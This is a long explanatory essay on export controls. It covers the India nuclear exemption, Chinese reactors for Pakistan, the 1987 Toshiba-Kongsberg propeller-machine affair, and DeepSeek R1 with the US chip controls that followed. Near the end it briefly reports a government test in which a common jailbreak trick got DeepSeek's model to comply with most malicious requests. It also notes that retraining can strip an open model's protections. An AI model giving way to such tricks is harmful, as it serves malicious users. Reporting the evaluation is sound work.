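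- It would work towards a treaty ending the production of material for bombs.

In March 2006 India set out a plan to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under inspection by 2014. Six of the 14 were of foreign origin and already subject to inspection, so the plan added eight. The eight reactors not among the 14 stayed exempt from inspection, as did India's fast breeder programme, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. India also agreed to shut down CIRUS, the reactor that had made the plutonium for the 1974 test.

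Congress changed American law in December 2006, and the IAEA board approved India's inspection agreement on August 1, 2008. The suppliers, by then 45 countries, met in Vienna later that month and could not agree on exempting India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand led the members that wanted conditions. They asked for trade to stop if India tested again, for a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, and for regular reviews.

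The members met again on September 4. American officials lobbied the reluctant governments at a high level, and on September 5 India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the moratorium and the other promises, which gave the smaller countries a public commitment to cite. China had also raised doubts but did not block the decision, and the group adopted the exemption on September 6. Because consensus requires only that nobody objects, governments that disliked the exemption could accept it without endorsing it.

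The exemption allows members to sell nuclear goods to India for its inspected civil sites, although India does not accept full-scope safeguards. It is based on India's promises, including its moratorium on testing, but does not require trade to end if India tests. The members will consult if one of them thinks circumstances call for it. The 2006 American law does end American cooperation after a test, and several other governments said they would expect trade to stop. The response to another Indian test would therefore again depend on each country's own laws and interests.

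In 2011 the suppliers took back part of the 2008 exemption by agreeing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to members of the NPT, a condition that excluded India without naming it.

### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

Pakistan asked for an exemption like India's and did not get one, but China still supplied it with reactors. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had already built one power reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, and had agreed to build another. In 2010 it became clear that China would add two more. Chinese officials said a pre-2004 agreement with Pakistan covered the sale, relying on the exception for existing contracts.

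The United States and other members doubted this reading but could not stop the sale. China later built two much larger reactors near Karachi, which began commercial operation in 2021 and 2022, and started work on a fifth unit at Chashma at the end of 2024. The reactors are under IAEA inspection, but Pakistan's military sites are not, so the sales conflict with the 1992 condition unless the exception applies. It is hard to see how an agreement from before 2004 could cover reactors that the two countries negotiated a decade or more later.

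Just after persuading the other suppliers to set the rules aside for its partner India, the United States could not easily insist that China follow them to the letter with Pakistan. Critics of the exemption go further and say it caused these sales, but the dates do not support that. Chinese nuclear help to Pakistan sped up in the 1980s, as Sood complains, and the first two reactors at Chashma came before the exemption. China might have found a reason to sell more in any case.

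### Why India has not become a member

In May 2016 India applied to join the group, and Pakistan applied a week later. At the annual meeting in Seoul that June, members did not agree on whether to admit India. China argued that the group should first settle a common procedure for all countries outside the NPT, and some smaller members also wanted general criteria before admitting anyone. At the end of the year Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the group, drafted commitments for applicants outside the NPT, but members did not reach a consensus on them.

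Sood traces the dispute to an old uncertainty about whether the group is a club of governments committed to non-proliferation or should include every country able to export nuclear goods. The founders took the second view when they brought in France, which had not signed the treaty. Since the 1990s, however, support for the treaty has been one of the factors the group considers when admitting new members. Sood argues that China exploited this ambiguity to keep India out. He also faults India for its timing, because China's position had hardened since 2008.

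Between 2016 and 2018 India joined the missile regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group. China belongs to none of the three and could not block India's entry, which supports his view that China is the main obstacle. Pakistan and China also care about the order of entry to the suppliers group, because its consensus rule would let India, once a member, block Pakistan for good. In the meantime India follows the group's guidelines without a say in changing them.

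### Was the exemption sensible?

Supporters of the exemption argue that refusing to trade with India had failed. India had lost most foreign nuclear trade after 1974, and the suppliers had formally barred it in 1992, yet India had neither signed the treaty nor stopped making weapons. No one had a plausible plan for getting it to disarm. By Sood's account, India also had an impeccable record of not passing its nuclear technology to others. On this view, the suppliers gave up a demand that India would never meet and in return got inspections, stricter Indian export laws and a public commitment not to test.

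Opponents reply that most of these commitments were not new. India had observed its testing moratorium since 1998 and already refrained from exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Additional Protocol it signed was much narrower than the 1997 model and mainly covered information about its exports. Importing fuel for its inspected reactors also left India more of its own scarce uranium for its uninspected reactors, which could make plutonium for weapons. India also kept its bomb while receiving the nuclear trade that other countries had given up the bomb to get. The National Security Archive says the exemption "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

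The two sides disagree mainly about whether India would have conceded more if the suppliers had waited, and whether other countries would follow its example. India had refused to join the treaty for thirty-four years, so waiting would probably not have changed that. But it might well have accepted tougher terms for the trade, such as an automatic end to sales after a nuclear test. It needed uranium, and the three governments that asked for this condition gave way after a few days of American pressure. No member has left the treaty since 2008 to seek a similar bargain. Few could hope to get one, since India's size and its value to the United States as a partner had much to do with the offer. Pakistan, which has the same legal position and a worse export record, has been waiting for the same terms ever since.

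## Quieter Soviet submarines and the Western export-control committee, 1987

In the 1980s, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group was not meeting, an older informal regime was trying to keep Western technology from the Soviet Union. In 1987 the public learned that companies in two of its member countries, Japan and Norway, had secretly sold propeller-cutting machines to a Soviet shipyard. At the time, the US Navy was finding Soviet submarines much harder to hear, and many American politicians blamed the machines. That explanation was at best partly right, but it strongly influenced how the members responded.

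### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. By 1987 its sixteen members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) explains that the committee had no treaty behind it and that each government applied its decisions through national law.

Members kept three secret lists, covering nuclear items, munitions, and industrial goods with military uses. Most arguments were about the industrial list. The United States wanted strict controls, while Western Europe and Japan, which depended more on trade with the Soviet bloc, doubted that the controls needed to be so strict.

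To sell a listed item to a Communist country, a company applied to its own government, which could refuse or ask CoCom for an exception. Governments could decide alone on the less sensitive half of the industrial list. For other items, every member had to agree, normally within eighteen days, so one government could veto another's sale. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have never had that power.

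CoCom members could veto a sale only if the exporter's government submitted it for approval. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then supported the sale because similar presses were available from France. Investigators found that French firms had sold theirs without going to CoCom. France never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the American sale. The committee had no means of punishing France, and had only about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of about $500,000.

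### What the two companies sold

In *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, the Norwegian researcher Wicken (1988) traces the deal to autumn 1979, when a Soviet trade organisation asked a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of computer-controlled milling machines. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, which agreed to supply four for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. The Soviet buyers insisted that the controllers, the computers that guide the cutting, come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker.

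CoCom's rules limited such equipment to controllers that could command no more than two axes, or independent directions of movement, at once. These machines had nine, which let them cut the complicated curves of an advanced propeller. Both companies told their governments they were exporting two-axis equipment, and Toshiba Machine said it was for an electric power utility in Leningrad. Officials checked the paperwork but not the goods. The machines went instead to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and early 1984, and Japanese and Norwegian technicians helped set them up.

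According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine supplied four five-axis propeller machines in a second sale, disguised as drilling machines, and they were working in Leningrad by late 1984.

Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union more than 100 controllers since 1974, though most could handle only three axes. Wicken gives three reasons for the more serious sales: the company's computer division was close to bankruptcy, it specialised in the advanced controllers that export rules kept out of Eastern markets, and many European engineers thought the rules existed to protect American industry. A Norwegian technical magazine complained that American products sold almost freely in the Soviet Union, while Norwegian computers had to be slowed down first.

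### A warning that Japan and Norway doubted

Kazuo Kumagai, who had represented Wako Koeki in Moscow, lost his job and allegedly demanded money from Toshiba Machine for his silence. The company did not pay, and in December 1985 he described the sale in a letter to CoCom. Pentagon officials later said they had pieced the story together from several clues, and King's College London notes that both accounts may be true.

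CoCom informed Japan that month, but Japan's first inquiry produced no results. In December 1986 two senior Pentagon officials, Stephen Bryen and Fred Iklé, flew to Tokyo to explain the case in detail. Japan opened a full investigation only after the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, contacted his Japanese counterpart directly. Norway learned of the accusation from American officials at a CoCom meeting in late January 1987. Its trade ministry went through Kongsberg's export applications, which the company had falsified, and found no violation.

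The two governments had some reason to doubt the Americans, who had made many accusations since 1982. Norway's defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, said there had been several earlier calls "about wolves where there were no wolves". Officials also relied on companies to police themselves and found it hard to believe that two large, respected ones had deliberately broken the rules.

### Prosecutions, new laws and sanctions

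On March 12, 1987, Richard Perle, the Pentagon official responsible for export controls, told Congress that companies from two CoCom countries had damaged American security. The Washington Times soon named them. A State Department chronology, reproduced in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions for Violations* (1987), lists the dates of most of the steps that followed.

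| Step | Date | Time from Kumagai's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's prosecutor orders an investigation | February 27, 1987 | 14 months |
| Japanese police raid Toshiba Machine | April 30, 1987 | 16 months |
| CoCom holds a special meeting | July 1987 | 19 months |
| Japan's stricter export law passes | September 4, 1987 | 21 months |
| Norway's new export law passes | December 18, 1987 | 2 years |
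| US sanctions become law | August 23, 1988 | 2 years 8 months |

In May 1987 Japan banned Toshiba Machine from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year, and police arrested two of its senior officials. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned on July 1, although the parent company denied knowing about its subsidiary's sale to the Soviet Union. A new law raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine only 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two former executives suspended sentences.

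Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and charged its sales manager. It could not charge anyone else with export violations because the two-year time limit for prosecution expired on June 4, 1987, a day after the investigators ended their first inquiry. A new law extended the limit to ten years. Kongsberg, already in financial trouble, settled with its creditors that autumn, and what remained of the group took a new name.

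Congress wanted to go further. Members of the House smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from both companies, for two to five years according to Wrubel. The Reagan administration objected that other countries might retaliate and would become less willing to cooperate in CoCom. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*, American companies also began to lobby against the ban when they saw how much they would lose. Apple, for example, depended on Toshiba for a printer.

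The sanctions in the 1988 trade act were much narrower than those the Senate had proposed. For three years, they barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and, with some exceptions, barred the two parent companies from selling to the US government. Toshiba could still sell televisions and computers to the American public. By the time the act passed, Japan and Norway had already changed their export-control laws.

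### Did the machines make the submarines quieter?

A submarine's noise comes from its engines and pumps, the water flowing past its hull, and its propeller, and the Toshiba machines could affect only propeller noise. American politicians nevertheless said the sale had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its previous level. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to make up for it. King's College London found estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to measure it.

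The best evidence that Toshiba's sale had made Soviet submarines quieter was the timing. American officials said they had followed a noisy Soviet submarine back to port and found it much quieter when it next went to sea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, Toshiba said that a French firm had sold the Soviet Union similar machines in the 1970s, but American sources replied that the submarines had become silent only after Toshiba's sale.

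Other evidence suggests that the quieting began long before the Toshiba machines were installed. Norwegian defence researchers said that many small improvements since the late 1960s had halved the noise about every three years. In 1985 Norway's chief of defence listed the Oscar and Typhoon classes among the quieter new submarines. The first Oscar appeared in 1981, two years before any Toshiba machine was installed in Leningrad. In June 1985, almost two years before the sale became public, The Christian Science Monitor's *The contest for undersea supremacy* reported that the Soviets were closing the gap.

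According to Morskoy Sbornik (1996), the Russian navy's journal, naval leaders ordered work on quieter submarines in 1940, and the navy set up a research department for it after the war. Quieting measures rose from about 5% of the cost of a nuclear attack submarine in the 1960s to 10% in the 1980s. In 1981 the head of the Soviet navy and the president of the Academy of Sciences led a seminar at which naval engineers proposed designing whole submarines around reducing noise. The article credits this work with making ships 30 times quieter and does not mention Toshiba. It celebrated the department's fiftieth anniversary, so its writers had little reason to share the credit. But they say progress came to depend on the most modern equipment in shipyards and factories, which the Soviet Union had tried to buy from Toshiba and Kongsberg.

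Senior American naval officers also stressed the role of Soviet design. Two days before Perle spoke to Congress, Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars told a Senate committee that design changes had reduced the noise from the submarines' equipment and hulls. He later called the recent gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

Espionage was another suspected cause. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about seventeen years before his arrest in 1985. The navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Walker's spy ring was responsible "in no small measure" for the quieter submarines. Wrubel combines the two explanations, arguing that Walker's information showed the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could hear its propellers and led it to look for better machine tools. This is plausible, but Soviet engineers had been working on noise for decades and already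 knew that it mattered.

Technical experts from Norway and the United States reached a more limited conclusion, that the machines could help the Soviet navy make good propellers much faster. Soviet scientists probably knew the right shape for a quiet propeller, and skilled workers could finish one by hand, as American shipyards still largely did. But handwork was slow, and the navy had about 300 submarines to equip.

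The nine-axis machines that began the affair may deserve less weight in explaining the quieter submarines, because by June 1987 some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had used them for aircraft carriers and had used the five-axis machines from the second sale for submarines. Norwegian police also reported that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold Soviet plants 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controllers over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. These other sales make Toshiba less important, but they strengthen the broader claim that Western equipment helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

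Soviet designers were probably responsible for most of the quieting, while Western machines helped shipyards fit better propellers to more submarines sooner. Measurements of submarine noise were secret, so it is impossible to give exact shares. A similar question about how much of a rival's progress came from borrowed technology arose in 2026, when Moonshot was accused of relying on distillation (training an AI model on the outputs of a more capable one).

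### Why the explanation mattered

Companies often broke CoCom's rules, and most cases drew little political attention. Wicken argues that this one drew more because of the claim about submarines, and that officials in the Pentagon's export-control office had a reason to publicise it. Early in 1987 the House of Representatives had approved a proposal that would have freed about 40% of controlled goods and reduced the Pentagon's say over exports to other CoCom countries. In July Perle told Congress that the bill would "open the way to dozens of Toshibas".

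The story also suited politicians with other aims. The United States had a large trade deficit, for which many Americans blamed Japan. Those who wanted to keep out Japanese goods could vote for sanctions alongside those who wanted to force Japan to open its market. Many in Japanese business thought that the Pentagon had exaggerated the threat, perhaps to press Japan into developing a fighter aircraft jointly with the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Was Toshiba Flap a U.S. Bid to Horn In on Fighter Deal?*

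If Congress had accepted DeMars's explanation, it would have had much less reason to punish anyone, and export controls would have seemed less useful. If it had put most of the blame on Walker, the remedy would have been better security in the US Navy. The Navy was also developing new ways to detect submarines, a response that did not depend on the cause. It had spent or budgeted $15 billion on this between 1983 and 1987, much of it before the affair became public.

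Still, the companies had broken the rules, which justified better enforcement whatever the effect on submarines. Japan and Norway admitted that their penalties had been too weak, but they might not have rewritten their laws within months if the machines had gone to a power plant, as Toshiba Machine had claimed.

### Shorter lists and the end of CoCom

At the special meeting in July 1987, CoCom's members agreed to improve licensing and enforcement. Senior officials met again in January 1988 and settled on a bargain in which members would enforce the rules more strictly, as the United States wanted, and shorten the control lists, which would ease restrictions on ordinary trade for the Europeans and Japanese. A shorter list was also easier to police and harder to dismiss as protection for American companies. By March 1988 Japan had significantly tightened its enforcement, as The Christian Science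 Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported.

The lists soon became much shorter than planned, because the threat that had justified them was disappearing. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989. CoCom cut the industrial list sharply in 1990 and replaced it with a shorter "core list" in 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union broke up. Russia and its former allies wanted Western trade and investment, and Western governments wanted those countries' reforms to succeed. The members closed CoCom on March 31, 1994, and kept their national controls while they negotiated a successor.

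The stricter enforcement agreed in 1988 lasted about six years as a common policy, although the new Japanese and Norwegian laws outlived CoCom. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1995, included Russia as a founding member and dropped CoCom's veto, so each government decides on its own sales. If a member licensed the sale of an advanced machine for making propellers to a country the others distrusted, they could object but not block it.

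## DeepSeek R1 and the response in 2025

When CoCom closed in 1994, the United States lost its veto over other members' sales of advanced technology. In October 2022 it began to restrict exports of the best AI chips to China, mainly through its own export law. On January 20, 2025, a little-known Chinese company called DeepSeek published R1, an AI model that came close to the best models American companies were selling. Several governments restricted DeepSeek's app within weeks. The United States tightened its chip controls that spring, then loosened them in the summer and again the following winter, but DeepSeek was probably not the main reason for any of these changes.

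### What was new in January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the best-known one, o1, in 2024 and kept its trained parameters private. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 and released it as an open-weight model, which anyone could download, run or modify.

DeepSeek started with a model it had already trained on web pages and books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It gave this model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and DeepSeek rewarded the attempts that ended in the right answer, without showing the model any human solutions. During this training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Its score on a difficult American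 school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because its answers were often hard to read and mixed languages, DeepSeek added example solutions and further training to produce R1.

R1 scored 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for OpenAI's o1, and 65.9% on a coding test, against 63.4% for o1. It did much worse than o1 on short factual questions, scoring 30.1% against 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from China.

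R1 surprised people mainly because of who made it. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that R1 matched the rate at which AI had been getting cheaper and better for years, so somebody was likely to produce such a model about then. Few expected it to come from a Chinese laboratory whose staff had trained almost entirely in China. American companies were further ahead than R1's scores suggested, since OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a few weeks earlier.

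OpenAI alleged, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had trained its model by distillation from OpenAI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said that DeepSeek had not deliberately added any. If OpenAI was right, R1 was weaker evidence of what a Chinese company could do without learning from American models.

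### What the $6 million paid for

The widely quoted training cost of about $6 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published a month before R1. The figure covers the final training of V3, the general-purpose model on which the company built R1. That training used 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which gives $5.576 million.

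That figure covers only the computing time for the final training run. It excludes salaries, the cost of building a data centre, and the earlier research and trial runs that DeepSeek needed to settle on a design. R1 needed another 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000 at the same price, which brings the computing cost of the two final training runs to just under $6 million.

CSIS cites a much larger estimate from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry consultancy that relied on anonymous sources. It estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. This is too broad a measure of R1's cost, because the same servers could train many models and High-Flyer also used AI for trading. Still, a newcomer with $6 million could not have repeated what DeepSeek did.

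DeepSeek's efficiency was real. American university researchers soon reproduced some of its results, and American companies began to adapt its methods. The efficiency also fit an existing trend. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months.

### The market reaction and the measured gap

On January 27, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting the company's market value by $589 billion, and the Nasdaq fell by 3.1%. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Investors had assumed that leading AI required enormous spending on chips, and DeepSeek seemed to show that it did not. The low training cost that alarmed them had been public since December. Nvidia's shares later recovered most of the loss. Dario Amodei,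 Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies respond to cheaper training by building better models, and so spend more.

The US government published its own tests on September 30, 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance.

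The security gap was wider. When testers used a common trick to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Guo and colleagues had acknowledged that such tricks could work on R1. They also warned that users can weaken a public model's protections by retraining it.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to treat them with some caution, but a later CAISI test partly favoured DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, found that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

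In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated the American lead at about eight months. It used a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability from the tasks it solves, as if they were exam questions. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. The gap was much larger on CAISI's set, which included private tasks that the model could not have seen in training. The estimate covers only publicly released models, not any stronger ones that companies keep to themselves. But on this evidence, DeepSeek had not caught up with the best American models more than a year after R1.

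### The chip controls and the chips DeepSeek used

The October 2022 rules blocked a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. According to CSIS, US officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a much weaker chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed within one of the limits.

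Nvidia found a much quicker way. Its chips contain tiny electrical fuses, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on finished A100 chips to slow their data exchange to below the limit without reducing their processing power. It sold these chips in China as the A800, and with slightly more redesign it turned the newer H100 into the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that its rules were not working as intended, but it did not block the A800 and H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the year after the first rules exceeded $9 billion, although not all of that was for AI chips.

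Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the stricter rules. The chip has much less processing power, which makes it poor for training large models, but its fast memory suits it to inference (running a model after training).

| Chip | When Chinese companies could buy it under US rules | DeepSeek's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | High-Flyer had over 10,000 by mid-2022; DeepSeek used some to prepare for R1 |
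| H800 | Until October 2023 | Trained V3 and R1, according to DeepSeek |
| H20 | From late 2023 until April 2025 | About 30,000, according to SemiAnalysis |
| H100 | Never | About 10,000, according to SemiAnalysis; unproven |

If DeepSeek used H100s, it had good reason to hide them. Some Chinese media reported that it had trained R1 on them, but the design of V3 supports DeepSeek's account. For example, DeepSeek's engineers arranged the training so that chips kept calculating while data travelled between them, which is especially useful when the links are slow. That is strong evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s and could have trained V3 on them alone, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek also had H100s.

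Most of the chips behind R1 were therefore probably legal when DeepSeek or its parent bought them. The case is closer to Pakistan's 1978 purchase of inverters, which no control list yet covered, than to Toshiba Machine's falsification of export papers. But here the seller had designed the goods to fall just outside the rules.

### What governments did

| Date | Step | Time from R1's release | DeepSeek's part in it |
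|---|---|---|---|
| January 30, 2025 | Italy blocks DeepSeek from processing Italians' data | 10 days | Caused it |
| By February 6, 2025 | Taiwan, Australia and South Korea bar the app from government devices | Within 17 days | Caused it |
| April 9, 2025 | US requires licences for the H20 | 11 weeks | Probably sped it up |
| May 2025 | US announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | About 4 months | None visible |
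| July 2025 | US promises to license the H20 | Almost 6 months | An argument |
| January 12, 2026 | US House passes a bill on remote access to chips | Almost 12 months | Background at most |
| January 13, 2026 | US eases its rule on the H200 | Almost 12 months | Background at most |

The fastest responses concerned the app and where it sent people's data. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' information in China. Italy's data protection regulator asked the company for an explanation on January 28. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory" (Garante, 2025).

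Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems on February 4. Its home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the reason was the risk to the government, not the app's country of origin (Euronews, 2025). Taiwan and South Korea acted the same week (Fortune, 2025). In the United States, New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia soon barred DeepSeek from state-owned devices, and bureaus of the Commerce Department told staff not to use it. The Czech government followed in July. Its cyber security agency's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* drew partly on classified information from foreign partners.

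European regulators came closest to a common response when they widened a joint task force on ChatGPT to cover other AI services. But each regulator acted under its own powers, and the results varied. Berlin's regulator asked Apple and Google in June to consider removing the DeepSeek app in Germany, and neither removed it. Italy's ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a review of the regulatory response.

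South Korea's data protection regulator had more success. New downloads stopped in mid-February, after DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered the country's privacy rules. The company made changes, and the app returned at the end of April. *DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement.

None of these measures reduced DeepSeek's capability. R1's weights were public, so a company in a country that had banned the app could run the model on its own servers without sending data to China. The bans may have kept DeepSeek's market share low in the West, but worldwide downloads rose by 960% in nine months. By Microsoft's figures, DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus and 43% in Russia.

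In April 2025 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering two tougher steps against DeepSeek itself, blocking it from buying American technology and barring Americans from using its services. Insurance Journal (2026) listed countries' actions against DeepSeek up to January 2026 and included no decision on either step.

#### The H20 licence requirement

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. R1 had strengthened the case for this restriction, because reasoning models use a lot of computing power each time they answer, which made chips for running models more important. RAND had called for limits on the H20 on February 5, about two weeks after R1's release. But the H20 had been a gap in the controls since before R1. In December 2024 the United States had restricted sales to China of the fast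 memory used in AI chips, yet Nvidia could still sell the H20, which contained it.

The trade war probably determined when the letter was sent. It went out on the day the United States raised its tariffs on China to 125%, shortly after China had restricted exports of seven rare-earth metals. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, Trump administration officials later said they had always intended the H20 restriction as a bargaining chip. They may have come up with this explanation afterwards, since they first gave it in July, when they needed to justify dropping the restriction. The government never turned the letter into a formal rule.

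#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, before R1 came out. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, partly to stop smuggling and to limit Chinese companies' use of data centres in other countries. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. The administration wanted other countries to build their AI systems on American chips, a policy aimed more at Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, than at DeepSeek. According to Baker McKenzie, the government had still not formally rescinded the rule in January 2026.

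#### The H20 reversal

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on July 10, 2025. Four days later the company said that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. The restriction had lasted about three months, less time than the 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan had lasted before the main waivers.

Officials gave two reasons for lifting the control on Nvidia's H20 chip. They said Chinese developers who could buy Nvidia's chips would stay dependent on American technology, leaving Huawei less room to grow. They also cited China's hold over rare earths. Lutnick linked the decision to getting rare-earth magnets, although the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. DeepSeek mattered mainly because some observers took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, which made it easier to defend lifting one of them.

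#### The H200 and Congress

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) implemented this with a rule on January 13, 2026, under which it would judge each application separately instead of presuming it would refuse. The bureau's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), presents the change as a way to strengthen national security.

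Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out the main conditions:

- The processing power exported to China and Macau must stay below half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
- The exports must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American buyers need.
- The exporter must identify certain foreign users of the chips, including those who would use them remotely.
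- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

The testing requirement also brings the chips onto American soil, where a new 25% tariff applies to them.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 is also better than the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train R1, which the United States barred from sale to China in 2023. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the American rule could let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They doubt that the rule's conditions can be enforced once the chips are in China. The Chinese government may limit purchases more than the American rule does. Its customs service reportedly stopped H200s at the border for a time, and officials told companies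 to buy them only when necessary.

Members of Congress from both parties criticised the H200 decision at a hearing on January 14, 2026. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December. It would give Congress 30 days' notice before the government licensed advanced chips for China, much as Congress gets for arms sales. Another bill would make companies offer chips to American buyers first. Both were still pending in mid-January. On January 12 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent over the internet but would not stop Nvidia from selling H200s.

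### Did the controls fail?

People who wanted looser chip export controls and people who wanted tighter ones both cited R1. Those who thought the controls had failed pointed out that a Chinese company had nearly matched o1, even though the controls were meant to keep a large American lead. Some also argued that the shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek to become efficient. V3's design gives this some support, since part of it compensates for slow links between chips.

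RAND's analysts reply that American companies also work hard on efficiency and can use the same discoveries on far more chips. If scarcity were an advantage, they argue, start-ups with little computing power would lead the field. A shortage of chips also limits how many experiments a company can run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the embargo on advanced chips was the company's main constraint, and he had little reason to exaggerate the embargo's effect.

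RAND and CSIS both conclude that the export controls could work but came too late. DeepSeek trained on H800s, chips that the United States had meant to keep out of China, and it had a year to buy them after officials noticed the mistake. RAND estimates that if the first rules had worked, DeepSeek would have had to use chips with about a seventh of the H100's processing power.

Imposing the chip controls earlier might only have delayed R1. High-Flyer already had more than 10,000 A100s before there were any controls, and V3's final run used only 2,048 H800s, so the older chips might have been enough for a similar but slower run. Supporters of the controls can also blame each Chinese success on the latest loophole, which makes their view hard to disprove. CSIS is more careful than most and says that controls can at best slow China's progress.

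The measured American lead of about eight months in 2026 could mean that the controls were holding DeepSeek back, or that American companies had more money and experience. The best evidence that the controls held it back is probably Liang's complaint about the chip shortage. The H200 decision eased that shortage while the American government was also describing AI as a race.

### The case for cooperation

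Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew a different lesson from R1. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, they argue that the closer two rivals are, the less sense it makes for them to race. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might reasonably run. If both are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race.

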